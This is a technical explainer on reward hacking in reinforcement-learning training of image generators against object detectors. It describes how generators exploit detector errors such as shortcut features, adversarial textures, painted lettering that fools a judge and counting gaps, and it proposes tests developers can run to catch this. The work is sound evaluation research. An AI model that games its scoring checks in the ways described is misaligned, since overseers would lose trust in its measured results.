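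Zhang and Liu measured variety by generating eight pictures for each of 200 prompts and comparing them using DINOv2, a vision model that represents each picture as a list of numbers. The average distance between two pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.36 before training to 0.24 after. They also compared only the correct pictures, because wrong pictures can be wrong in many ways and removing them could reduce variety by itself. On the 127 prompts with at least three correct pictures from each model, the distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24.

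"Correct" here means that the detector passed the picture. If a picture matches its prompt but the detector misses a half-hidden laptop, the picture counts as a failure and is excluded from the comparison. The second pair of figures therefore doesn't reflect the variety lost to false rejections.

Among passing pictures, the distance fell from 0.39 to 0.25 on two-object prompts and from 0.30 to 0.24 on single-object prompts. The larger fall on two-object prompts could mean that the generator was learning to avoid overlap, but it could also come from stronger training pressure, since training raised the pass rate much more on those prompts. The training set contained no single-object prompts, so the loss of variety on them must have carried over from other prompts.

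Wang and colleagues saw a similar simplification in another generator, FLUX.1-dev. After Flow-GRPO training on GenEval prompts, most of its pictures looked like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to one another. They also scored the pictures with UnifiedReward, a model that rates images from 1 to 5. As the GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.89, the rating for style fell from 3.24 to 3.09 and the rating for coherence fell from 3.62 to 3.51. The rating for agreement with the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45, because GenEval prompts don't mention the details that had disappeared.

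These changes are small on a five-point scale, and Wang and colleagues' human study covered only text rendering. The main evidence for flat drawings on GenEval prompts is therefore the example pictures, where the change is obvious.

When FLUX.1-dev was trained against a detector, its images drifted towards drawings, although every prompt asked for a photograph. Detectors do badly on the cartoons and sketches in COCO-O, but many COCO-O images contain several objects in a scene, while the trained generator draws a few large, coloured objects on an empty background. This difference probably explains why the generator drifted towards drawings anyway, since objects in such a drawing may be easier to detect than those in a cluttered photograph. The drift is good evidence that training removes clutter, but it doesn't show that training removes styles on which the detector performs poorly.

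### Is the detector to blame, or the training method?

Any training method that favours the best pictures in a group might narrow a generator's output, whichever judge scores them. Zhang and Liu's account of Flow-GRPO predicts this. The amount of noise is fixed, so the generator can't explore more widely when it fails, but it can learn to turn many starting points into the same successful picture. Zhang and Liu predicted that variety would fall wherever the pass rate rose, and it fell for all six types of prompt.

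One example is hard to explain by the detector alone. A generator trained without the KL penalty drew "a cow and a horse" in nearly the same composition every time, yet the detector passed only 3 of 32 pictures, compared with 9 before training. At least for this prompt, the loss of variety didn't help more pictures pass.

The training method also affects how much quality a generator loses under the same detector and rules. Wang and colleagues' own method, GDRO, trains on groups of pictures that the starting generator made in advance, with a term that keeps the top-ranked picture in each group probable. At the same GenEval score of 0.85, GDRO had lost 0.04 points of coherence and 0.07 of style, while Flow-GRPO had lost 0.09 and 0.12. GDRO's example pictures also kept more detail, so a generator can reach that score without drawing flat pictures. However, GDRO's corrected score, which combines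 the reward with the UnifiedReward ratings, eventually declined too.

Flow-GRPO changes images in different ways depending on the reward. With an OCR reward, Wang and colleagues found that the lettering became huge and upright and crowded out the rest of the scene. They also show a sign with slanted text that people could read correctly but that scored only 0.50. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that training with other rewards led to excessive photorealism, even for prompts that ask for a cartoon. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training on PickScore, a model of human preferences, tended to reduce image quality, while training on OCR slightly reduced aesthetics.

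Most likely, the training method strongly affects how much variety disappears, while the judge affects which pictures remain. No experiment described here tests this directly. A direct test would train the same generator several times with the same method, prompts, KL penalty and number of updates, changing only the judge. One run would use Mask2Former, and another would use a judge that accepts partly hidden objects as readily as people do, adjusted to pass the same share of the starting generator's pictures as Mask2Former does.

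People or a simulator would then measure how often objects overlap in each run's output. Variety and overlap should fall by similar amounts in both runs if the method alone is responsible, but overlap should fall further in the Mask2Former run if false rejections matter. Hong and colleagues have already used a detector, a preference model and a multimodal model as rewards, so a similar set of runs could provide much of this comparison.

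Another test needs only one training run. Before training, people mark which of the starting generator's pictures are correct, and the developer divides those into pictures the detector passed and pictures it failed. After training, the developer counts how often each kind of layout still appears. General narrowing would affect layouts regardless of how often the detector had failed them, while false rejections would mainly affect those it had failed often.

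### A check before training

A developer can measure many of these false rejections before training begins. For occlusion, the simplest method is to build scenes from cut-out objects whose full outlines are known. For example, a program can place a book beside a laptop, then move it to cover 10% of the laptop, 20%, and so on up to 80%. Because the program places both objects, it can calculate the hidden share exactly without using the detector being tested. At each step, the developer runs the complete reward, with the threshold and rules that training will use, and records how many images it rejects.

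Steps of 10% are worth the effort because accuracy can drop suddenly. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), a model estimated each object's orientation while a black rectangle covered more and more of the object's box. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as coverage rose to 40%, but it was 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. In *TDBench* (2025), vision-language models examining pictures taken from above stayed at least 90% accurate until the visible part of an object fell below 60% to 70%. Neither test used a detector as a reward, so Mask2Former's accuracy may drop sharply at a different level of occlusion.

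The prompt in this test should ask only for "a book and a laptop", because if it included "above" or "right of", sliding the book would also change whether the picture is correct. People should look at a sample from every step, because at some point they too will stop accepting that the picture shows a laptop, and a detector failure beyond that point isn't a false rejection. A separate series should leave the laptop fully visible and add objects around it, since clutter alone lowered Grounding DINO's confidence.

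Pasted objects can have unnatural edges and lighting, so the developer should repeat the check on real photographs. *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection* (2022) gives an automatic way to select these from COCO. The method places an object in a "separated" group if its labelled mask is in several pieces, like a car seen behind horses, and in a "partially occluded" group if the mask is in one piece but another object covers part of the object.

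To test styles, the developer takes one set of prompts and replaces "a photo of" with "an oil painting of", "a watercolour of", "a cartoon of", "a line drawing of" and "a 3D render of". Another version can ask for a view from directly above. The starting generator draws each version, people remove the pictures that don't match their prompts, and the reward scores the rest. Any of these remaining pictures that the reward fails is a false rejection. With 200 pictures per style or step, the margin of error on each rejection rate is at most about 7 percentage points.

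The differences between these rates matter more than their average. If the reward rejects 5% of correct pictures whether or not their objects overlap, training puts little pressure on the generator to avoid overlap. If it rejects 5% of correct pictures with fully visible objects but 40% of those with a half-hidden object, training will reproduce the book-and-laptop example. The developer can then try a lower threshold or a detector with a stronger backbone, or keep the affected prompts out of the detector reward. Differences between styles need to be checked within individual prompts, because GRPO compares only images generated from the same prompt.

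The developer should also save the starting generator's pictures with their prompts and noise seeds. Comparing them with the trained generator's pictures for the same prompts and seeds will show whether objects still overlap and whether the watercolours still look like watercolours.

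## Textures and shortcut features: wrong images the detector accepts

A detector can also pass a picture that doesn't show what the prompt asked for. Training makes pictures that pass more common, so an error that affects one picture in fifty at the start can affect most of the generator's output by the end. Two kinds of pattern cause these errors. An adversarial texture raises the detector's confidence even though people see no sign of the object in it. A shortcut feature is a visible cue, such as a background, a colour or a characteristic part, that the detector accepts in place of the whole object.

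Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a zebra". If the detector reports a zebra in a faint speckle spread over an empty meadow, the speckle is an adversarial texture. If it reports one in a striped blanket hanging over a fence, the stripes are a shortcut feature. Anyone who looks at the blanket can guess that the stripes caused the error, but the speckle looks like ordinary grain.

### Cues that stand in for the object

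Detectors learn from labelled photographs, in which objects rarely appear alone. Ties appear on shirts, and computer mice beside keyboards. If a cue reliably predicts the label in those photographs, a detector can reach high accuracy without checking for the whole object. This weakness shows only when the cue appears without the object, which is rare in photographs, but a generator can learn to produce such images often.

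In the simulated robot scenes described earlier, Grounding DINO's confidence scores stayed high when the target was hidden because it was marking similar items nearby. A reward built on this detector could pass many pictures that contain only a similar object, not the requested one.

A detector can also mistake part of an object for the whole. It has to accept parts to cope with occlusion, but a detector that recognises a bicycle from a single wheel behind a hedge may also accept a wheel with nothing attached to it. A developer who switches to a detector with fewer false rejections should therefore measure its false acceptances again.

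The clearest shortcut in a trained generator is the painted lettering in Black and colleagues' experiment, where "sixx ttutttas" appeared above eight turtles. The judge, LLaVA, wrote a short description of each picture in answer to a general question such as "what is happening in this image?", with no instruction to count anything. BERTScore, a measure of language similarity, then compared the description with the prompt. If the prompt asked for six turtles, a description that mentioned six turtles scored well, whatever in the picture had led LLaVA to write "six".

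Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, which means fooling a model with the written name of a thing. They show example pictures but don't report how much of the output contained lettering. Judging from the misspelling, the generator probably didn't need to produce a correctly spelled word by chance before training could reinforce lettering, because a similarity score can rise a little when lettering is barely readable and a little more when it improves.

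An object detector that counts masks wouldn't make this mistake, because the written word "six" doesn't add a turtle to the count. GenEval's colour check may be more vulnerable because it uses CLIP, which written words are known to mislead. Writing "purple" on a grey bear might change CLIP's colour classification. None of the experiments described so far reports this, but a developer can test for it before training by adding colour words to ordinary photographs.

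### What gradients reveal and scores hide

The detector errors that training can exploit depend partly on what information the training method gets from the detector. Some methods differentiate the reward, calculating how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and use the result to update the generator's weights. Others, such as DDPO and GRPO, use only the score.

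For a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$, the reward changes by approximately

$$r(x + \delta) - r(x) \approx g \cdot \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the list of each pixel value's effect on the score. If the change has total size $\rho$, the most effective choice points along $g$ and gains $\rho \lVert g \rVert$. A change of the same size in a random direction typically gains or loses only $\rho \lVert g \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the square root of that is about 887. One gradient step can therefore be almost 900 times as effective as a typical random change. The best of 24 random changes would still achieve only about 1/450 of the gradient's gain.

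This is a difference in speed, since small gains can add up over many updates. Security researchers regularly fool image classifiers using only the scores, by trying many small changes to one picture and keeping those that help. A generator's task is harder because it must learn a pattern that works across many prompts and starting points while drawing only a few dozen pictures per prompt.

GenEval's threshold makes the search even harder. If a speckle raises the detector's confidence in "zebra" from 0.05 to 0.20, the image still gets no reward for the zebra at a threshold of 0.3, so GRPO gets no signal to strengthen the speckle. The threshold also blocks gradient methods, because most small changes to the pixels don't change the thresholded score. A developer who rewards the raw confidence instead, perhaps to get a smoother training signal, removes this protection.

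Shortcut features are much easier for GRPO to find than textures because the generator may already draw them. Zhang and Liu point out that if an outcome has probability $p$ in a single picture, a group of $G$ pictures contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^G$. If 5% of the starting generator's pictures contain a striped blanket that the detector accepts, 71% of groups of 24 will include at least one. If a speckle that the detector accepts appears by chance in one picture in a million, only about one group in 42,000 will include it.

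Hong and colleagues note that the developers of an earlier method, RL Diffusion, had already suggested that access to gradients makes reward hacking easier. This was a hypothesis. More direct evidence comes from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, who treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. They measured how much of a picture's score a small change can remove:

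$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, r(x) - \min_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \,\right]$$

Kim and Sim call $S$ sharpness, and a high value means that the scores depend heavily on fine detail. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with gradients from HPSv2, a model of human preferences, and tracked the scores of two other preference models that had no influence on training. Sharpness correlated negatively with both scores, at −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness causes the decline, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate.

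In their next, more convincing experiment, they maximised an estimate of the lowest score among slightly altered versions of a picture, rather than the picture's own score, and they applied the same idea to small changes in the generator's weights. The table shows the results for AlignProp, a gradient method, on one set of test prompts.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 (used in training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
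|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| After ordinary AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| After AlignProp with the altered objective | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

In a small study of two larger generators, the 17 participants also preferred the look of the pictures made with the altered objective in 57% to 65% of comparisons.

The altered objective raised the training reward more than ordinary training did. That would be surprising if ordinary training had found a texture that reliably earned a very high HPSv2.1 score. It seems more likely that gradients tied to fine detail led training in unhelpful directions. Kim and Sim also didn't isolate a pattern and show that it produced a high score by itself. They used preference models, and they leave extending the work to methods such as PPO, a relative of GRPO that uses only scores, for future research.

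### Has score-only training ever found an adversarial texture?

A convincing demonstration would have to train a generator on scores alone, have people confirm that the accepted images don't show the object, and show that the detection disappears when the fine pattern is removed. No experiment described here meets all three conditions for an object detector, though several come close in some respect.

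In one run, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for producing images with larger compressed file sizes. The images eventually lost all recognisable content and became high-frequency noise. Training on a score alone can therefore lead to pure noise when each small step towards it raises the score. But noise does make compressed files larger, so the reward was accurate and the run doesn't show a generator exploiting a scoring error.

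On the project's web page, Black and colleagues write that the generator eventually destroyed any meaningful content to maximise the reward on all their objectives, one of which was a learned predictor of aesthetic ratings. If the ruined pictures still received high ratings, the predictor was responding to something people wouldn't recognise as beauty, which would be close to an adversarial texture. However, Black and colleagues took their reported examples from the last version of each generator before its pictures deteriorated, and they didn't test whether the ratings depended on fine detail.

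He et al. write that generators often find "adversarial solutions" to a flawed reward, such as extreme saturation or visual noise. They cite two works for this, one of which they classify elsewhere in the paper as a method that uses reward gradients and the other as a method that learns from preference pairs of images. Neither uses GRPO or DDPO, so they provide little evidence about what generators find when trained only on reward scores.

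Nobody appears to have shown this for object detectors, which is only mildly reassuring because few researchers have looked. Most papers report average scores and a few example pictures, and a faint texture wouldn't show up in either.

### Malformed objects

A more common problem is an object that is recognisable but badly drawn, such as a tennis racket with a bent frame. Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models give lower scores to pictures with such flaws. They compared the scores for 202 pairs of generated pictures, each with one clean and one malformed picture for the same prompt.

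| Judge | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Malformed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM (multimodal model, checks the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward (multimodal model, rates the image) | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |

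Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 71% of pairs. For example, both pictures for "a photo of a bird above a scissors" received the full score of 1.0. Detectors learn from photographs of real objects, which include no five-legged dogs to reject, so training does little to make their scores depend on how many legs a dog has.

When Grounding DINO gave the two pictures different scores, it scored the clean one higher 46 times and the malformed one higher 13 times. Its score therefore slightly favours well-drawn objects. The ties matter more, because GRPO gives pictures with equal rewards equal advantages. If a warped bicycle and a well-formed one both score 1.0, training makes both more probable to the same degree.

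Many of these pictures aren't strictly false acceptances. A person might agree that a picture with a bent racket matches "a photo of a tennis racket" and still call it a bad picture. The fault is then a loss of quality, which the reward never measured. A picture becomes a false acceptance when the damage changes what it shows. For example, Hong and colleagues found human bodies merged with bear heads, which don't satisfy a prompt for a person and a bear.

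They then trained Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO's score for about 3,000 steps. Automatic quality measures fell, as described earlier, and the pictures became simpler and centred on the requested objects. Many contained duplicated or distorted parts. The results for the smaller version of the generator were less negative on the WISE benchmark, which uses GPT-4o to rate the pictures.

| Generator | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
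|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B after training | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Janus-Pro-7B before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B after training | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |

All three ratings, including aesthetics, rose for the smaller generator, although its automatic aesthetic score had fallen during training. The two aesthetic measures used different judges and probably different prompts, so both could be accurate for the pictures they scored. For the larger generator, realism and aesthetics fell slightly. Perhaps the smaller generator often failed to draw recognisable objects at all, so training on a detector made its pictures more realistic, while the larger one had less to gain and lost detail.

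These results don't show that detector training causes malformed objects. Hong and colleagues built a separate model to recognise malformations, and with it they found no meaningful improvement in the runs trained only on Grounding DINO or other existing rewards, which suggests that those rewards have little effect on malformations. Malformations are also common in other generators. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 112 people examine about 30,000 pictures from four recent generators, and these people marked at least one visual defect, such as a malformed hand or garbled text, in about 59% of the pictures. A developer who finds warped bicycles after training needs to compare their rate with the starting generator's before blaming the reward.

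### Where does the noise come from?

Over-trained generators often produce grain, over-sharpened edges with faint echoes beside them (ringing), or a regular grid. These patterns could well be adversarial textures, but they could also have no effect on the detector, or come from the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture.

Wang and Yu traced much of the grain in training pictures to the sampler in Flow-GRPO. At each step it removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise, so that the pictures in a group differ. The two amounts should balance so that the noise level falls to zero on schedule. Let $t$ be the current noise level, where 1 is pure noise and 0 a finished picture, and let $\Delta t$ be the size of the step. The next level should be $t - \Delta t$, but Wang and Yu show that it is

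$$\sqrt{(t - \Delta t)^2 + \frac{(\sigma_t \Delta t)^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}{2t}\right)^2}$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the fresh noise. The two extra terms are always positive, and they grow with the size of the step. Training uses few, large steps to save time. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting of 0.7, the formula gives a noise level of about 0.08 in the finished picture, where there should be none. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) likewise reports that this sampler visibly corrupts pictures at intermediate steps and makes the reward less informative.

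Noise added by the sampler explains the grain in pictures saved during training, and that grain should be there even before the first update. Sampler noise can't directly explain grain in the trained generator's normal output. Wang and Yu's evaluations, like Zhang and Liu's, use a deterministic sampler that adds no fresh noise, so any grain in those pictures must come from the generator's weights.

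*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how grain gets into the pictures. Each GRPO update moves the generator's predicted steps towards the steps that led to high-scoring pictures, and those steps include random noise added by the sampler. If a noise pattern tends to accompany high scores, the generator gradually learns it. Noise unrelated to the score averages out over many pictures, but only approximately in a run of limited length, and a reward that ignores grain does not remove what remains.

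Tan and colleagues found that every method they tested with this kind of sampler made the generator's predictions less consistent from one denoising step to the next. Their own method cut low-level visual defects by 49%. It changes both how the generator explores and how it learns from the results, so the 49% reduction doesn't measure how much of the damage came from imitating noise.

The survey of GRPO by Liu and colleagues describes a proof that the sampler's excess noise creates artifacts, which reward models may then mistake for "texture detail". The proof covers only the sampler, so an experiment is needed to show that reward models give noisier pictures higher scores. Because GRPO compares pictures within a group, grain affects training only if some of the 24 pictures are grainier than others and score differently because of it.

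Wang and Yu found that pictures often contained too much detail after training on PickScore or HPSv2, which are models of human taste, and they suggest that this may be a way to exploit those rewards. Object detectors seem less susceptible. When Wang and Yu replaced the usual sampler with one that leaves no excess noise, the generator reached the same GenEval score of 0.97 sooner. If excess noise had been helping many images pass, the cleaner sampler should have lowered the final score, although both runs were so close to the maximum that a small effect wouldn't show.

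He and colleagues show noisy pictures of a storefront with a blurred background, made by a generator trained with an OCR reward. The OCR engine reads only the lettering, so the reward doesn't discourage this damage. For both detectors and OCR engines, the most likely explanation is that training introduces the noise and the reward fails to remove it. Janus-Pro builds a picture as a sequence of tokens and doesn't use Flow-GRPO's sampler, so its distorted objects need another explanation.

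### A test: alter the picture and score it again

A developer can check whether passes depend on fine detail by altering the images slightly and rescoring them. A light blur or JPEG recompression removes much of the fine pattern, and cropping a few pixels from the edges shifts the remaining image relative to the detector's processing grid. The changes should be mild enough not to change people's verdicts. Kim and Sim's sharpness measure is stricter because it searches for the most damaging small change, but it needs the reward's gradient. Blurring and recompression work with any detector, though some textures may survive them.

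The developer might take 300 of the trained generator's pictures that passed the detector and ask people which ones match their prompts. Suppose people accept 240 and reject 60. The developer then blurs all 300 lightly and runs the detector again. If 3% of the accepted pictures and half of the rejected ones now fail, many of the wrong passes depended on fine detail. If about 3% of both groups fail, the cause is probably something larger, such as a shortcut feature or a rule gap.

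The accepted pictures are an essential control because blur also lowers the detector's confidence in correct detections. Verdicts are most likely to flip for pictures that only just passed, so the developer should record confidence values and compare pictures that started at similar levels. Counting prompts need their own control group because, with GenEval's threshold of 0.9, even a small drop in confidence can change the verdict. If an object touches the edge of the picture, trimming can also change its bounding box and therefore the verdict on its position.

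Shortcut features usually remain after blurring, since a blurred striped blanket still has stripes. The developer can test for them by covering the suspected cue or replacing the background and checking whether the detection disappears. For example, covering the lettering above the turtles would show how much LLaVA's score depended on it.

The same approach can show whether noise is raising the reward in a particular run. The developer generates pictures with the deterministic sampler, removes the grain with a light denoising filter and scores them again. If the scores don't drop, the detector wasn't rewarding the grain. The developer can also run the untrained generator with the training sampler, because any grain in those pictures can't come from training.

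A developer could also build the alterations into the reward by scoring several altered copies of each picture and keeping the lowest score. This resembles Kim and Sim's altered objective and needs no gradients, but it multiplies the computation needed for scoring. The generator would then learn to produce pictures that still score well after those particular alterations, so the final check should use different ones.

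## Counting objects

A counting clause in a GenEval prompt requires the detector to mark every object exactly once, whereas most other clauses need only one good box for each object. A single missing or extra box therefore changes the result. If the prompt is "a photo of four apples" and the detector finds only three of the four in a correct image, the image fails.

### Two kinds of counter

The reward programs described so far count objects by detecting them and counting the boxes above the confidence threshold. A developer can look at those boxes to see which objects the count includes.

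A regression counter estimates the number of objects without marking each one. It usually predicts a density map, a grid of small values that add up to the count. To make training maps, developers place a blurred spot with a total value of 1 at the centre of each object, so a photograph of 40 apples gets a map that adds up to 40. The predicted map for a new picture might add up to 38.6, and it doesn't separate the individual apples.

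The size of the blurred spot is arbitrary, which causes trouble with large objects. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *YOLO-Count*, shrank photographs by up to a factor of four and padded them back to their original size, so the objects became smaller but their number stayed the same. Three density counters gave higher counts when the objects were larger. CountGD, a counter based on detection, stayed fairly stable. Zeng and colleagues' own regression counter avoids the problem by spreading a value of 1 evenly over each object's mask:

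$$y(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{M_i(p)}{N_i}$$

Here $K$ is the number of objects, $M_i(p)$ is 1 if pixel $p$ belongs to object $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_i$ is the number of pixels in object $i$. A large apple and a small one therefore each add 1 to the total.

Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu (2025) found in *D2D* that detectors count more accurately than regression counters when a picture contains few objects, and less accurately when it contains many. Accuracy also depends on the particular model. On the test photographs of FSC147, a standard counting collection, Zeng and colleagues measured an average error of 13.0 objects for CountGD and 17.8 for the density counter CLIP-Count. However, CountGD was built for counting, unlike Mask2Former.

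### How the settings decide the count

Suppose the prompt specifies six apples and the generator draws six in a heap. Four are in full view, and the detector gives each a confidence above 0.9. The fifth is partly covered and gets 0.62, and the sixth is mostly hidden and gets 0.35. The detector also puts a second box on one of the front apples, with a confidence of 0.55.

Suppose this detector also deletes one of two overlapping boxes, as many older detectors do, when the area they share exceeds a set fraction of the total area they cover. In this heap, the second box on the front apple overlaps the first by 0.6, and the fifth apple's box overlaps its neighbour's by 0.45. All other overlaps are small. The graded reward described earlier is $1 - |6 - \hat{c}|/6$ for a count of $\hat{c}$.

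| Confidence threshold | Overlap limit | Count | Graded reward | Exact-count reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.3 and an overlap limit of 0.4, the program deletes the fifth apple's box because it treats the box as a duplicate of its neighbour's. The settings in the last row give the right number by accident, since the program misses the sixth apple and counts a front apple twice.

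Six apples in a well-spaced row would probably read as six at every one of these settings, so training would favour rows over heaps.

A threshold that works for one detector can be wrong for another. Ghosh and colleagues chose 0.9 for Mask2Former on counting prompts. In *Iterative Object Count Optimization for Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Zafar, Wolf and Schwartz (2024) got the best results from the detector YOLO at 0.3, on prompts for up to 25 objects. They suspected that small numbers need a higher threshold than large ones. Yoo and colleagues used the detector OWLv2 to steer a generator towards the requested number, then used CountGD to check the pictures. The pass rate was 51.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 55.5% at 0.2, 43.5% at 0.5 and 32.5% at 0.8.

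### What a generator could gain from each error

Counting errors differ in direction, and the direction determines what training would encourage.

| Error | Effect on the count | What training would encourage | Seen in trained generators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching objects share one box | Too low | Objects spaced apart, or a surplus object hidden in a cluster | Spacing yes, hidden objects no |
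| One object gets two boxes | Too high | A broken or doubled object in place of a missing one | Such objects yes, but no evidence that they raised a count |
| The detector counts a reflection | Too high | One apple beside a mirror in place of two apples | No, only possible |
| The detector counts a picture of an object | Too high | An apple on a poster or a jar label | No, only possible |
| The detector counts a background item | Too high | Plain backgrounds | Yes |
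| The detector misses a background item | Too low | Small or blurred surplus objects left in the scene | No, only possible |

Counting errors are only one possible cause of the wide spacing and plain backgrounds in the Flow-GRPO pictures described earlier. The doubled objects are also weak evidence that a generator has exploited counting errors, because Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs and overlapping outlines under every reward they tried, including a human preference model that doesn't count anything. The clearest case of a trained generator exploiting a counting error is still the lettering above the turtles, although the judge in that case wasn't a detector.

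Missed objects can make a surplus object profitable. Suppose the detector finds each object with probability $q$, independently of the others, and never adds a false box. A picture with the requested $n$ objects passes with probability $q^n$. A picture with one object too many passes if the detector misses exactly one, which has probability $(n+1)(1-q)q^n$. The wrong picture therefore passes more often than the correct one when

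$$1 - q > \frac{1}{n+1}$$

When the prompt asks for four apples, a picture of five passes more often than a correct one only if the detector misses more than 20% of apples. When it asks for ten, a miss rate just above 9% is enough for a picture of eleven to pass more often. At a miss rate of 10%, pictures of ten apples pass 35% of the time and pictures of eleven pass 38%. The graded reward is also higher for eleven, averaging 0.93 compared with 0.90 for ten. These figures assume that misses are independent. Real misses aren't, because a heap hides several apples at once, but the calculation shows why errors that do little harm at small numbers can mislead training at larger ones.

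Below that limit, a reward model that counts poorly can still improve a generator's counting. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports better counting after GRPO training with CLIP as the reward, although CLIP counts poorly. The paper attributes this to GRPO using only the ranking of pictures within a group, so the reward can be inaccurate as long as correct pictures tend to score higher. In a test with ten counting prompts, CLIP consistently gave higher scores to the wording with the right number. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because GRPO compares different pictures for the same wording.

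### Counting accuracy after training

In Zhang and Liu's tests, Flow-GRPO training raised strict counting accuracy from 0.55 to 0.94 on 80 prompts that were not in the training set. Without the KL penalty, it reached 0.96. The counts came from GenEval's Mask2Former, the same detector that supplied the reward, and no person checked them.

The training set contained only 160 distinct counting prompts, repeated until they made up 29% of the samples. These were probably all the prompts that GenEval's template can produce, minus the test prompts. The template combines 80 object classes with the numbers two, three and four, which gives 240 prompts, and 80 of those are in the test. The generator was therefore probably trained on every class in the test, and a prompt such as "four benches" was new only in its combination of class and number.

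A smaller training run by Zhang and Liu tests transfer to new objects more directly. They trained on about 14,000 pictures and left out 20 object classes. Counting accuracy on those classes, again measured with the same detector, rose from 0.55 to 0.65, so at least some of the skill carried over.

Much of the gain in the full Flow-GRPO run came from making successes more reliable. The starting generator already produced at least one passing picture in 32 attempts for 99% of the counting prompts. With eight attempts per prompt and the detector used to choose among them, it would match the trained generator's single-attempt accuracy. Passing pictures also became more alike. The average distance between them fell from 0.34 to 0.20, the largest relative drop among the six prompt types, though the comparison covered only eight counting prompts.

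He et al. tested whether counting extends to larger numbers by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects and then prompting it for ten and eleven. Their method, GARDO, applies the KL penalty mainly to images whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other models.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
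| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

He and colleagues don't say which model counted the objects in this test. They used GenEval's official detector pipeline for their other GenEval scores, so it was probably Mask2Former. The rise from 0.01 to 0.38 is large enough to suggest that the generator learned something about number beyond the prompts it was trained on. But at ten objects, a modest miss rate can make a picture of eleven pass as ten. Without hand counts, the accuracy of 0.38 could be too high or too low.

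### Counters that steer a generator

Other researchers use a counter's gradient to correct individual pictures without retraining the generator. They often recount the pictures with a different tool, which makes their results useful here. *Counting Guidance for High Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) uses the gradient of a regression counter's squared relative error to adjust the picture during denoising. In one example, a prompt for ten apples produced three apples without guidance and ten with it.

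Zafar and colleagues add an artificial word to the prompt and adjust its numerical representation until the counter's output matches the requested number. One version uses only CLIP-Count as the counter. Another rescales CLIP-Count's total at every step to match the number of boxes YOLO detects. The table gives the average counting error, measured in objects.

| Pictures optimised against | Error according to CLIP-Count | Error according to YOLO |
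|---|---|---|
| No counter | 15.6 | 14.93 |
| CLIP-Count | 4.13 | 11.36 |
| CLIP-Count, rescaled to match YOLO | 9.34 | 7.72 |

Each version scores best on the counter that guided it. Optimising against CLIP-Count cut the error by 74% when measured with CLIP-Count itself, but by only 24% when measured with YOLO. The test may explain part of that difference, because YOLO covered only 20 of the object classes and counts large numbers of objects poorly. In a separate comparison, 50 people judged the steered picture closer to the requested number 88% of the time, so the improvement was real, but choosing between two pictures doesn't measure its size.

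More of the improvement remained after a recount when a detector guided the generator. A thresholded count has no useful gradient, so Yoo and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a steep curve and pushed each box's confidence above or below the threshold as needed. They used OWLv2 as the detector and had 22 volunteers count the objects in pictures from 50 prompts. The share of correct pictures rose from 24% to 40% by the volunteers' counts and from 22% to 42% by CountGD's.

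Large numbers of objects remain difficult. Zeng and colleagues asked for 25, 50, 75 and 100 objects and counted the results by hand. Their counter brought pictures much closer to the target than earlier methods did. Guidance from density counters left large errors, which they attribute to differences between real photographs and generated pictures. Guidance based on CountGD did not change the number of objects and made the pictures look worse.

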